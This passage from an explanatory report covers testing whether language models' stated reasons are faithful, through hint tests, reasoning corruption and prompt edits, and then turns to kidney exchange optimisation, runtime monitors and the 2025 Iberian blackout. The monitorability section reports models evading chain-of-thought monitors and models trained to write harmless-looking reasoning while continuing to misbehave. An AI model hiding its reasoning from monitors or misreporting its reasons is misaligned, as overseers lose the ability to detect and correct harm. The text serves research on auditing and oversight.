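One test adds a known influence and checks whether the reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it as follows:

1. Ask the language model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Pick one of the wrong options at random and ask again with a hint that points to it, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the answer changes to C, count the hint as having influenced it.
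4. For those cases only, check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The best-known results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues. Barez and colleagues report that in that paper's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Young tested twelve open-weight language models on 498 questions, measuring how often they acknowledged hints about the answer. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. The type of hint mattered more. The models acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but a claim about their own earlier answer only 35.5% of the time.

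DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its score in the earlier study. Young suggests that the score was higher because his hints were more explicit and his criterion for an acknowledgement was looser, and that the online version of the model may also have changed.

The measured rate depends on the criterion used to judge the reasoning. The overall rate was 69.7% when Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method, which searched for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to three other language models, gave 82.6%. For the professor hint, the two methods gave 53.9% and 97.3%. Reasoning that mentions the professor but then presents the answer as worked out independently would pass a keyword search, but a stricter judge might reject it. Rates from studies with different judges are therefore not comparable.

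The result also depends on which text the auditor reads. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, though final answers are often short and may omit the hint for that reason alone. Either way, a customer who sees only the final answer may never learn of an influence that the lender could find in its logs.

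Hint tests can make reasoning look less faithful than it is, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge, citing Zaman and Srivastava. A model's stated reasoning may omit the hint and still correctly report other considerations that affected the answer. Young also compared a single run with the hint to a single run without it. Some answers may have changed by chance, since output can vary even at a temperature of zero, and in those cases it was accurate to leave out the hint.

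A high score can also mislead, because it doesn't show that the other steps in the reasoning affected the decision, or that the language model's stated reasons would include an influence the testers didn't think to plant.

### Corrupting or cutting the reasoning

A different test changes the reasoning itself. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, started with questions that a language model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They inserted an error into one step, for example by changing a 2 to a 7, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. If the final answer was now wrong, they counted the error as having carried through to the answer.

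With Gemma-2-9B, a small language model from Google, this happened in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on exam questions and 40.9% on harder reasoning tasks. Gemma's normal accuracy on the three sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%. Jia and Mu conclude that written reasoning has little effect on the answer in easy tasks but contributes to it in hard ones. The pattern also appeared in a small Llama model, but was weaker in a DeepSeek model trained specifically to reason.

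They attribute nearly all of the explained variation to the difficulty of the task and almost none to the kind of error. Their own figures suggest that the kind of error can matter too. On multistep arithmetic, changed numbers carried through in 64.5% of cases, while false statements carried through in at most 24.2% on each of three computational tasks, including multistep arithmetic.

Jia and Mu's further claim, that the written reasoning did not determine the answer if the language model recovers the correct one, is too strong. A language model that detects the false 7 and restores the 2 has used the written reasoning. It may also have more than one way to reach an answer. Barez and colleagues describe a test in which researchers deleted "144 = 12 × 12" from an explanation of the square root of 144, and the language model still answered 12. The deleted step may have contributed to the original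 answer even though the language model could reach 12 without it. Edited reasoning may also be so unlike anything the language model would write that the model's response to it reveals little about normal use.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoid that last problem by leaving the reasoning as it is. They cut it after each step and have the language model finish it 50 times from that point. If V is the share of those runs that end in the original answer, the importance of a step is

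V after the step − V before the step

In one geometry problem, the language model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup, and later that its error might be in the coordinates of point A. The first remark didn't change V, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94%, an importance of 0.42, even though the two look equally important. Other language models that tried to pick out the important steps from the text did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was achievable.

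Most of these results come from small language models solving mathematics problems. One finding matches Jia and Mu's: the hardest problem sets almost always produced at least one step that mattered, and the easier ones did so less often. This is encouraging for monitoring a language model through a long and difficult task, but less so for our lender. Comparing an income with three times a repayment is very easy, so the written reason may have little influence on the decision.

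### Editing the input

A good explanation should also let its reader predict what the language model would do with a different input. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system called CHIVE that tests such predictions on odd behaviour in ordinary use. It has four steps:

1. Run a language model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
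2. Have Claude Opus 4.6 look for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the answers, and write a yes-or-no question that detects it.
3. Have Claude make 10 to 15 edits to the prompt and collect 30 new answers for each.
4. Have Claude judge whether the results support the proposed explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies `max` by a random number between 0 and 1, rounds down and adds `min`. With the values 10 and 2, the rounded part is between 0 and 9, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers, claiming that it ended at 9. When CHIVE renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, only 1 of 30 answers had the mistake. Further edits narrowed down the cause:

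| Change to the prompt | Answers with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Both parameters renamed `a` and `b` | 3% |
| Only `max` renamed, to `a` | 17% |
| Only `min` renamed, to `offset` | 7% |
| Parameters renamed `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| Surrounding program removed | 93% |
| Comment added on what the parameters do | 73% |
| Gemma asked to look for bugs | 43% |

Gemma apparently relied on what the pair of names suggested rather than on the arithmetic. With 30 answers for each version, the 95% interval is about 70% to 95% for the original names and 1% to 17% for `a` and `b`, so chance does not plausibly explain the difference. The fall from 87% to 73% after the comment could easily be chance. CHIVE's report lists the request to look for bugs as evidence against a rival explanation, but that request halved the error rate, so the names are not the only thing affecting it.

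Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether tools that read a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a text, help predict such effects. Claude Opus 4.8 received a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. In some runs, it could also query one of three tools up to five times. An activation oracle answers questions about the activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in sentences, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them down into labelled features.

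None of the three tools improved the predictions. The score was the chance that Claude gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen edit that worked than to one that didn't. Across all the Gemma settings tried, the tools changed this score by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every interval included zero. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better with the tools than Claude. The tools often picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's output stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that worked.

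These kinds of tools can still be useful, and have helped auditors find odd behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a language model. The CHIVE study excluded methods that alter activations, because those come close to running the experiment itself. It also used only behaviour that an edit to the prompt could change, whereas auditors most need such tools when editing the prompt can't settle the matter. Since CHIVE searches for strange behaviour, its results can't be used to estimate how common such behaviour is.

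The main experiments ran with written reasoning switched off, so they don't measure whether chains of thought are faithful. In one example from a smaller set with reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B was asked to choose two shows from a list of fourteen. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 answers, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the show moved from the top of the list to the bottom, the number fell to 4. Popularity may have contributed, but the reasoning left out the show's position in the list, which had a larger influence. This is a concern for companies that use language models to rank job applicants.

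### Training a language model to predict its own behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues also trained two language models on CHIVE's results to answer, yes or no, whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. Both improved substantially, even on planted hints and a source of prompts that were absent from training. They did almost as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had read the same conversations.

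When Karvonen and colleagues trained a different language model on the same data, it predicted the first model's behaviour equally well, so the improvement probably doesn't come from introspection. A trained language model's answer about itself is therefore a prediction, which may be useful but has no special authority.

Training models to write full explanations worked less well. One test used posts asking whether the writer had behaved badly, with the user's opinion added at the end. After training, Qwen3-8B's explanations attributed the verdict to the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed the verdict, and in 82% of the cases where it hadn't. Young's method counts only the first group, so it would have shown a rise from 1% to 84%, even though the explanations still didn't indicate whether the opinion had changed the verdict. A hint test therefore also needs cases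 in which the hint made no difference.

### Monitorability and GPT-6 Astra

Safety researchers often require less from a chain of thought than a refused applicant would. *Monitorability* is the degree to which an observer can identify particular aspects of a language model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. If the chain of thought includes "she lives in the wrong district, so refuse", it gives a monitor the information it needs, even if the rest of the reasoning had no effect on the decision.

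GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, performed worse on this measure. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's report of a "substantial decrease" compared with previous models. According to the same report, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), this means Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information when the model misbehaves.

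In its safety overview, OpenAI said that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade the monitors. OpenAI had seen no sign of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text, and it found Astra less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate safety and security restrictions.

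OpenAI expects the trend to continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied two imperfect proxies: how well a language model reasons without writing anything down, and how far it can control what its chain of thought contains. Both tend to rise as companies develop new ways to build and train models. The first fits what Jia and Mu found. As language models improve, more tasks become easy for them, so they need written reasoning less often. By November 2026, OpenAI was reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra evaded monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

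Monitoring can also make a language model's stated reasons less reliable if developers use the results in training. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers rewarded language models for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor. The models learned to write such reasoning while continuing to misbehave. A company should therefore not use its audits of stated reasons to train the model.

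### Auditing reasons for refusals and rankings

These studies suggest a procedure for the lender, or for an employer that uses a language model to rank applicants.

1. Use the deployed system, with the same language model, instructions and temperature. Results from another version may not apply.
2. Draw cases at random from real decisions, and include approvals. If the system approved other people with the same shortfall in income, the shortfall alone can't explain a refusal.
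3. Before running anything, write down what each stated reason predicts. "Income below three times the repayment" predicts that an income of 3,000 will usually bring an approval.
4. Change the stated reason everywhere it appears. If the form shows 3,000 and the payslip still shows 2,700, the language model may react to the contradiction. If the decision stays the same, a second reason may have been enough on its own, so change both before rejecting the first.
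5. Change things that the reasons don't mention, such as name, sex, address, religion and the language of the letter. For a ranking, also change the order of the candidates. With ten candidates, the employer can rotate the list so that each one occupies every position, and run each of the ten orders three times.
6. Make some edits that shouldn't matter, such as rewording a sentence, to see how much the decisions vary anyway.
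7. Run the original and each edited version about 30 times to look for large effects. When the refusal rates are near one half, the 95% margin on the difference is about 25 percentage points.
8. Repeat any surprising result with fresh runs. Among twenty edits with no effect, a test at the usual 5% level will on average produce one false alarm.

Detecting small effects takes far more runs. In the earlier study of loan decisions, the sentence about religion had an average effect of 3.7 percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, the lender would need about 2,900 independent runs of each version if refusal rates were near one half. It should spread these runs over many applications, because even thousands of runs of one application don't measure the effect on others. Comparing two versions of the same application can reduce the number of runs needed.

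Suppose the lender tests our applicant, who has been in her job for six months, and gets these results:

| Edit | Refusals in 30 runs | What the lender may claim about this application |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | The system usually refuses it, but not always |
| Income raised to 3,000 | 3 | Income strongly affects the decision, as the stated reason suggests |
| Time in job raised to two years | 12 | Time in job matters too, so the stated reason is incomplete |
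| Sentence about religion removed | 27 | The test found no large effect, but one of up to about 17 points remains possible |

The lender can't conclude that the language model concealed the effect of the applicant's time in her job, because the experiment measures influence and not intent. The lender also can't conclude that it has found every influence, because it has tested only the edits that somebody thought of.

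To make a claim about refusals in general, the lender needs to test a random sample of them. If changing the stated reason has the predicted effect in 285 of 300 refusals, the lender can be 95% confident that it would have that effect in between about 92% and 97% of the refusals the sample was drawn from. Running both versions of each case 30 times takes 18,000 runs.

Predicting decisions correctly from the stated reasons is weaker evidence. If people in one district tend to have low incomes, "low income" will predict many refusals even when the language model is reacting to the address. Only changing the income or the address while keeping the other fixed can show which one affects the decision. Wang (2026) similarly argues in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* that when language models give accounts of people's decisions, predicting a choice, giving a plausible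 reason for it and explaining it are separate achievements that each need their own evidence.

The lender can use the experiment to tell the applicant that the system approved her application in 27 of 30 runs when her income was 3,000, and that her time in the job also affected the result. Both statements are based on measurements, and the language model's own explanation did not mention her time in the job.

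## Checking whether the proof's assumptions hold in use

A proof covers every case that its environment model and assumptions allow, while an audit covers only cases like those sampled. But the program gives no signal when conditions in use fall outside the cases the proof covers. The theorem is still true and the certificate still passes its check, so people have to rely on other evidence to notice that neither applies any more.

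| What goes wrong | Example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The data are wrong | The lender has an applicant's income wrong | A second source, such as a payslip, disagrees |
| The environment model leaves out some dynamics, meaning how things change from moment to moment | A schedule ignores how fast a power station can raise its output | Measurements miss the predictions in the same direction again and again |
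| Something happens that the environment model doesn't include | A kidney donor becomes pregnant | Staff often override the plan by hand |
| The running code differs from what engineers proved | They proved a design, then wrote the program separately | The program and the design give different results for the same input |
| The hardware fails | A memory chip changes a 0 to a 1 | A second computer gives a different result |
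| Somebody works against the system | Applicants learn the lender's rule and overstate their income | Reported incomes bunch just above three times the repayment |
| The world changes | The lender's customers start to work irregular hours | Recent cases contain more errors than older ones |

These signs can suggest a problem but don't establish its cause. For example, errors that grow over time could mean that the world has changed or that somebody has learned to cheat. Some assumptions are easier to monitor directly, such as how quickly pilots respond to ACAS X.

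Kidney exchange shows the problem clearly. Solvers can prove their selection of transplants optimal, and hospitals record what happened to each planned transplant afterwards.

### How a kidney exchange selects transplants

A patient with kidney failure may have a relative who is willing to donate a kidney but is not compatible. An exchange lets such patient-donor pairs swap donors. In a *cycle*, each pair's donor gives a kidney to the next pair's patient, and the last donor gives to the first patient. A *chain* starts with a donor who has no patient of their own. This donor gives to the first pair's patient, that pair's donor gives to the next pair's patient, and so on.

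Surgeons carry out all the transplants in a cycle at the same time, because otherwise a donor could withdraw once his own patient had a kidney, leaving another pair that had given a kidney without one in return. A three-way cycle therefore needs six operations at once. According to *Position-Indexed Formulations for Kidney Exchange* (Dickerson, Manlove and colleagues, 2016), both the American exchange run by the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS) and the British national scheme limit cycles to three pairs. Chains can be longer because every pair receives a kidney before it gives one. If a donor backs out, the later patients miss their transplants, but they still have their own donors to offer in another exchange.

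Many exchanges select transplants with an integer program. For every permitted cycle or chain c, the program has a variable x that equals 1 if the exchange selects c and 0 if not. Each c also has a weight w, which is either the number of transplants in c or a score that gives some patients priority.

- objective: maximise Σ w_c x_c
- for each pair and each unpaired donor: the sum of x_c over all the cycles and chains that include them is at most 1

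Suppose there are three pairs, A, B and C. A's donor can give to B's patient, B's donor can give to A's or C's patient, and C's donor can give to A's patient. The exchange can select either the three-way cycle of all the pairs or the two-way cycle of A and B, but not both, because A is in each. If x₃ and x₂ stand for the two cycles, the problem is to maximise 3x₃ + 2x₂ with x₃ + x₂ ≤ 1. The three-way cycle gives 3. Multiplying the constraint by three gives 3x₃ + 3x₂ ≤ 3, and since x₂ is never negative, 3x₃ + 2x₂ can't exceed 3 either, so no selection gives more.

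Larger exchanges are hard to solve in theory because the number of possible chains can grow exponentially, but solvers have worked well in practice. Every British selection up to October 2014 took less than a second to compute, and the harder problem arose afterwards.

### Why most of the planned transplants did not happen

*Failure-Aware Kidney Exchange* (Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm, 2019) reports what happened to the transplants that the UNOS exchange planned between October 2010 and November 2012. Only 7% took place, 44% failed for a reason of their own, and 49% failed because another part of the same cycle or chain had failed first.

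These are shares of all planned transplants, since they add up to 100%. *A Feasibility-Seeking Approach to Two-stage Robust Optimization in Kidney Exchange* (Riascos-Álvarez, Bodur and Aleman, 2023) cites the same figures as shares of the failed transplants, which can't be right because 44% and 49% add up to only 93%. As shares of the failures, they would be about 47% and 53%. So more than half of the cancellations had a cause other than the cancelled transplant itself.

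The most common recorded reason that a planned transplant did not go ahead was a positive *crossmatch*, which stopped 16% of all planned transplants. A crossmatch is a laboratory test for antibodies in the patient that could make the body reject the donor's kidney. Testing every patient against every donor is impractical, so exchanges first predict compatibility from existing records and test only the patients and donors that the solver has matched. A positive result means that the solver's data wrongly showed the patient and donor as compatible.

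The other 28% failed for many reasons. Some patients had already received a kidney from a deceased donor or another exchange. Some patients and donors became too ill for surgery or died, and pregnancy or illness changed people's antibodies. Some unpaired donors lost patience and donated elsewhere or not at all, and some donors in chains backed out after their own patients had received a kidney. The solver's environment model included none of these possibilities and treated every compatible match as a transplant that would happen.

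The American figures come from the exchange's first two years and may be out of date, but Canada had similar trouble over a longer period. Riascos-Álvarez and colleagues report that between 2009 and 2018, 62% of Canadian cycles and chains with six transplants failed, and the programme could repair only 10% of those.

### When two planned transplants are better than three

Suppose each transplant in the example goes ahead with probability p, independently of the others. A cycle needs all of its transplants to go ahead, so the three-way cycle yields 3 × p³ transplants on average and the two-way cycle yields 2 × p². The three-way cycle is better only if 3p³ > 2p², which means p > 2/3.

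| Probability that a transplant goes ahead | Three-way cycle | Two-way cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.19 | 1.62 |
| 0.7 | 1.03 | 0.98 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

The last row is plausible. In the UNOS data, 7% of the planned transplants are known to have passed a crossmatch and 16% are known to have failed one, so Dickerson and colleagues estimated a pass rate of 7/23, or about 30%. The estimate is rough. It ignores every other reason for failure, which makes it too high as a value for p, but it also misses transplants that passed the test and were then cancelled because their cycle failed.

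At p = 0.6, the solver's proof is still correct, because no selection contains more than three *planned* transplants. But patients need transplants that take place, so the exchange has proved its selection optimal for the wrong objective. An exact solver with a verified certificate would have made the same choice.

Chains produce more transplants on average than cycles of the same size because the transplants before a failure can still go ahead. In a chain of three transplants, the first happens with probability p, the second with p² and the third with p³. At p = 0.6, the chain averages 1.18 transplants, compared with 0.65 for the three-way cycle. An objective that counts planned transplants gives both the same score.

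### Maximising the expected number of transplants

The obvious remedy is to give each cycle and chain its expected value instead of its planned value. A cycle's expected value is the sum of its weights multiplied by the probability that every transplant in it goes ahead. The solver can compute this before the search begins, so for cycles the problem remains an ordinary integer program.

Chains make the problem harder because the value of a transplant depends on every transplant before it in the chain. Dickerson and colleagues found that general-purpose solvers could not handle exchanges of realistic size when each transplant had its own probability of failure, so they wrote a special solver. Bidkhori, Dickerson and colleagues later found a more compact formulation that a general-purpose solver can use (*Kidney Exchange with Inhomogeneous Edge Existence Uncertainty*, 2020).

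The benefit depends on how much the exchange knows about which transplants are likely to fail. Dickerson and colleagues simulated failures on 161 real UNOS selections. When every transplant had a 70% chance of failure, the new objective raised the average from 0.52 transplants per selection to 0.67. When a quarter of the transplants had failure rates of up to 20% and the rest had rates of at least 80%, the average rose from 0.51 to 1.89, because the solver could pick the safer ones. In both simulations the solver used the true failure probabilities, which no real exchange has.

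Wrong failure probabilities often do little damage, as long as they lead the solver to the same choice between two-way and three-way cycles as the true probabilities would. When the true failure rate was 50% and the solver used 90%, the simulated exchange lost no transplants. When the true rate was 10% and the solver used 40%, the exchange lost about 0.6 transplants per selection, because the solver avoided three-way cycles that would usually have worked.

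The assumption of independence could matter more. Suppose the transplants in a cycle all succeed or all fail together, perhaps because they depend on the same hospital. Then the three-way cycle yields 3p transplants on average and the two-way cycle yields 2p, so the larger cycle is better at every p. At p = 0.6, the three-way cycle yields 1.8 transplants, compared with 1.2 for the two-way cycle, and an exchange that had switched to two-way cycles would have made the wrong choice. Failures in a real exchange are probably partly correlated.

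Raising the average may also leave some patients worse off. *Highly sensitised* patients have antibodies against most donors, so they have few possible matches, and those matches fail more often. Riascos-Álvarez and colleagues warn that maximising the expected number of transplants risks favouring patients who are easier to match. Dickerson and colleagues found that it could increase transplants for both highly sensitised patients and others, so this trade-off isn't inevitable, but an exchange should check its own results.

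*Fairness-Aware Kidney Exchange and Kidney Paired Donation* (Zhang, Dai and Li, 2025) describes a safeguard that requires the selection to include at least a certain number of highly sensitised patients. In its basic form, this constraint counts patients in the plan. Because planned transplants for highly sensitised patients fail more often, an exchange could satisfy the constraint in every selection and still give these patients few kidneys. Counting expected transplants would be better here too.

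### Planning for the worst case

When nobody can estimate how likely failures are, an exchange can use *robust optimisation*. It chooses a set of failures to guard against, such as "at most two transplants fail", and looks for the plan that does best under the worst failures in that set.

Suppose six pairs can form either two three-way cycles or three two-way cycles. Both plans contain six transplants, but they hold up differently.

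| Transplants that fail | Worst result with two three-way cycles | Worst result with three two-way cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

The guarantee depends on the assumed limit on failures. If the exchange allows for one failure and two occur, four transplants are no longer guaranteed. If it allows for three, neither plan guarantees any transplants, so the objective scores them equally. Bidkhori and colleagues think worst-case methods are often too conservative because every planned transplant fails in the worst case.

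One proposed compromise uses *conditional value at risk*, which is the average result over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. The solver balances this against the overall average. This again requires the failure probabilities, and because no simple formula gives the answer, the solver estimates it from random samples. The solution is less certain to be optimal, but the solver is answering a more sensible question.

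### Planning to repair

In practice, some pairs in a failed cycle may still be able to swap. In the example with A, B and C, suppose the crossmatch between C's donor and A's patient is positive. If B's donor can give to A's patient, A and B can swap without C.

If the fourth possible transplant, from B's donor to A's patient, also goes ahead with probability p, the three-way cycle with repair yields

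3p³ + 2p²(1 − p²)

The second term covers cases where the three-way cycle fails but the swap between A and B works. At p = 0.6 the total is 1.11 transplants, compared with 0.72 for planning the two-way cycle alone. The three-way cycle is now the better plan at every p above zero. Nothing about the patients has changed, and the best plan went from three-way to two-way and back only because the exchange asked a different question each time.

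Zhang and colleagues describe three repair policies, often called *recourse*. With no recourse, a broken cycle is lost. Internal recourse rearranges the pairs that were already in the cycle, as with A and B, and subset recourse can also bring in some other pairs. More freedom to repair saves more transplants, but it requires extra crossmatches and rescheduled surgery, which a hospital may not have time to arrange.

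A *two-stage* formulation takes the repair into account when it chooses the plan. In the robust version, the solver looks for

max over plans, min over permitted failures, max over repairs

of the number of transplants that remain. It has to consider how the exchange would repair each plan after each set of failures, so the computation grows quickly. According to Riascos-Álvarez and colleagues, one earlier method could handle only about 20 pairs and unpaired donors with internal recourse, and about 50 when anyone outside the original plan could join the repair. Their own method is faster on public test cases. It also allows different numbers of failures among people and among matches, because a donor who drops out and a positive crossmatch have different causes.

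An exchange should probably maximise the expected number of transplants after repair if it has good records, and use the robust version if it is too new to have them. In either case, the formula has to use a repair policy that the hospitals will really follow, because a plan that depends on repairs nobody has time to arrange is worse than one made without assuming any repairs.

### Faults around verified software

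Kidney exchange fails mostly because of problems with its data and events that the solver doesn't model. In verified software, the weak point is often the code that the proof doesn't cover.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined whether proofs' assumptions hold in use. A distributed system runs on several computers that have to stay consistent even when one crashes or a message gets lost. The researchers reviewed and tested three such systems whose developers had proved them correct, and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to users. None of the bugs was in the verified protocols, and most were where verified code met unverified code, such as the parts that read files or receive network messages. In one system, unverified code cut off long messages, which crashed the server that received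 them.

The proofs seem to have kept mistakes out of the protocols, since the researchers looked for them and found none. Three research systems are too few to show how common such bugs are, and the study doesn't show that unverified software would have done better. It does suggest testing the boundary between verified and unverified code. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit for this, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

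Certificates help with some of these problems. If a fault in the chip, the compiler or the solver's code makes the solver report a false optimum, a checker on another computer will probably reject the certificate.

### Comparing observations with the environment model

A *runtime monitor* is a program that compares what happens in use with what the environment model allows or predicts. It can check a fixed limit, such as a pilot's maximum response time, by comparing two numbers, but to check a probability it has to calculate how unlikely the observations would be if the model were correct.

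Suppose the kidney exchange assumes p = 0.7, but only 14 of the next 30 transplants it tests can go ahead. If p really were 0.7 and the results were independent, 14 or fewer would go ahead about 0.6% of the time, so the exchange should doubt its figure. The monitor must count only transplants that were themselves tested, because including those cancelled when another transplant failed would make p look much too low.

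Small changes take longer to detect. If p fell from 0.7 to 0.6, two-way cycles would become better than three-way ones when repair is impossible. The exchange would need about 170 results for an 80% chance of detecting the fall with a test at the usual 5% level. Until it did, it would keep choosing three-way cycles, though the loss at 0.6 is only 0.07 transplants per choice.

In a physical system, the delay itself can be dangerous. The car in the earlier proof has to brake if it is within 54.35 metres of an obstacle at one of its half-second checks, assuming that it can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared. If it is just outside that distance at one check, it is allowed to accelerate for another half second, and it will then have about 44 metres left but need about 55 to stop. It would hit the obstacle at roughly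 9 metres per second.

A monitor that compares the car's expected and actual braking would detect the wet road only after the car had started to brake, which is too late. It would need earlier evidence, such as gentle braking a minute before. The designers could instead always assume a wet road and have the car start braking at about 65 metres. That is safer, but on dry roads the car would brake 11 metres earlier than necessary.

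### Falling back on a simpler controller

A monitor also needs a way to respond when it finds a problem. One common design, the *Simplex architecture*, combines a complex controller with a simple one that engineers can verify. The complex controller, perhaps a neural network, drives the car most of the time. At each check, the monitor calculates whether the simple controller could still stop the car in time if the complex one gave the worst possible commands until the next check. If not, the simple controller takes over and brakes.

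The safety proof then has to cover only the monitor, the switch and the simple controller, not the neural network. Similarly, a plan validator makes it unnecessary to prove anything about the language model that wrote the plan. However, a cautious monitor will often interrupt the neural network, which is the better controller, including many times when the network would have been safe.

The fallback also has to be safe in the situation that triggers it. Braking is a good response to an obstacle, but the proof doesn't account for a car behind. An aircraft in flight can't stop. A kidney exchange can more safely stop, by cancelling a cycle before surgery and returning the pairs to the pool. Those patients will wait longer, which can do serious harm, but no donor will have given up a kidney without their partner receiving one.

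### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that the grid operators had calculated that morning that the system was *N-1 secure*, meaning it should be able to lose any one important element, such as a line or a power station, without further failures. Their check covered the loss of one element, but the blackout came from a chain of losses, each making the next more likely.

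The chain depended on voltage. A heavily loaded power line tends to lower the voltage, and a lightly loaded one tends to raise it. Generators and other equipment can also lower the voltage by absorbing *reactive power*, energy that flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Bialek (2026) explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* that reactive power doesn't travel well over long distances, so each region has to control its own voltage.

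About half an hour before the blackout, the grid began to oscillate. The Spanish operator reconnected ten lines, reduced exports to France and disconnected some reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. These steps damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage. The voltage stayed within the permitted range, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

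Then generators in Spain began to disconnect because of high voltage. At 12:32:57 the grid lost 355 megawatts in Granada. Nineteen seconds later it lost 727 megawatts in Badajoz, and a second after that another 928 across five provinces. Each loss removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power and left the lines more lightly loaded, so the voltage rose again and more generators disconnected. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected too.

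ENTSO-E found no single cause, but several of its findings concern things that a calculation with one loss at a time can easily miss:

- Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main grid, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little room before generators disconnected. Many generators also had protection settings that didn't follow the rules or suit the grid's needs.
- Renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was.
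- The rules for conventional power stations did not specify how quickly they had to respond to voltage changes.
- Operators switched the reactors by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest.

Most of these are missing dynamics. A grid can pass a check of its steady state before and after the loss of one component, and still fail if the voltage rises faster than anyone can respond. According to Enlit World, the final report recommends that operators account for rapid voltage changes both in planning and in real time. A better calculation might not have prevented the blackout, since the operators would also have needed enough equipment to act on it.

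The data also had gaps. Local network operators could not see the output of small solar installations in real time, and many of these installations disconnected during the cascade. EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, adds that one generator became unavailable the night before and nobody replaced it. The number of scheduled units that could control voltage was the lowest of the year. EPRI advises that simulations need accurate models and timely reassessment.

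A live alarm using the thresholds by which European rules classify incidents afterwards would have missed both the high voltage in Spain and the oscillations that preceded it. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of the final report, shows that the voltage was more than 10% above its nominal value for 16 seconds. The rules count this as a violation only after 30 seconds, and the oscillations violated no criterion either.

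The grid's fallback, which disconnected customers automatically, worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. Disconnecting customers helps when a grid has too little power, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further. As Bialek points out, engineers had studied high voltage much less than low voltage because they saw low voltage as the main danger. ENTSO-E now recommends that the automatic defence plans also cover fast changes in voltage.

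## Whether guarantees can reach open-ended environments

Engineers designed the Iberian grid and can measure most of it, yet their calculations missed the way it failed. An *open-ended* environment is even harder to model, because nobody can list everything that might happen in it. Household robots work in such environments, as do chatbots whose advice anyone might follow. Some researchers nonetheless hope to prove that AI systems will be safe in such environments, even systems more capable than people.

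### Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues named a family of such proposals *Guaranteed Safe AI*. Each combines a model of the environment (a "world model"), a safety specification and a verifier that produces the guarantee. The AI system can stay opaque, just as a language model can when a validator checks its plans.

The environment model has to cover every potential effect of the system that matters to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate the range of possible outcomes. People are among the hardest things to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a model can allow a whole set of human behaviours instead of predicting what a person will do. The verifier then has to prove safety for all of them.

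Suppose a household robot must never touch anyone while it is moving. It travels at 0.5 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs half a second and 12.5 centimetres to stop. If the model assumes that people can walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, a person could cover a metre in that time. The robot is therefore safe if it starts braking whenever a person comes within 1.125 metres. The proof doesn't depend on a theory of human behaviour, but in a small kitchen the robot would hardly ever move. If the model also allows for a child running at 4 metres per second, the distance grows to 2.125 metres.

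Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. These are some of the levels:

| Component | Weak | Stronger | Very strong |
|---|---|---|---|
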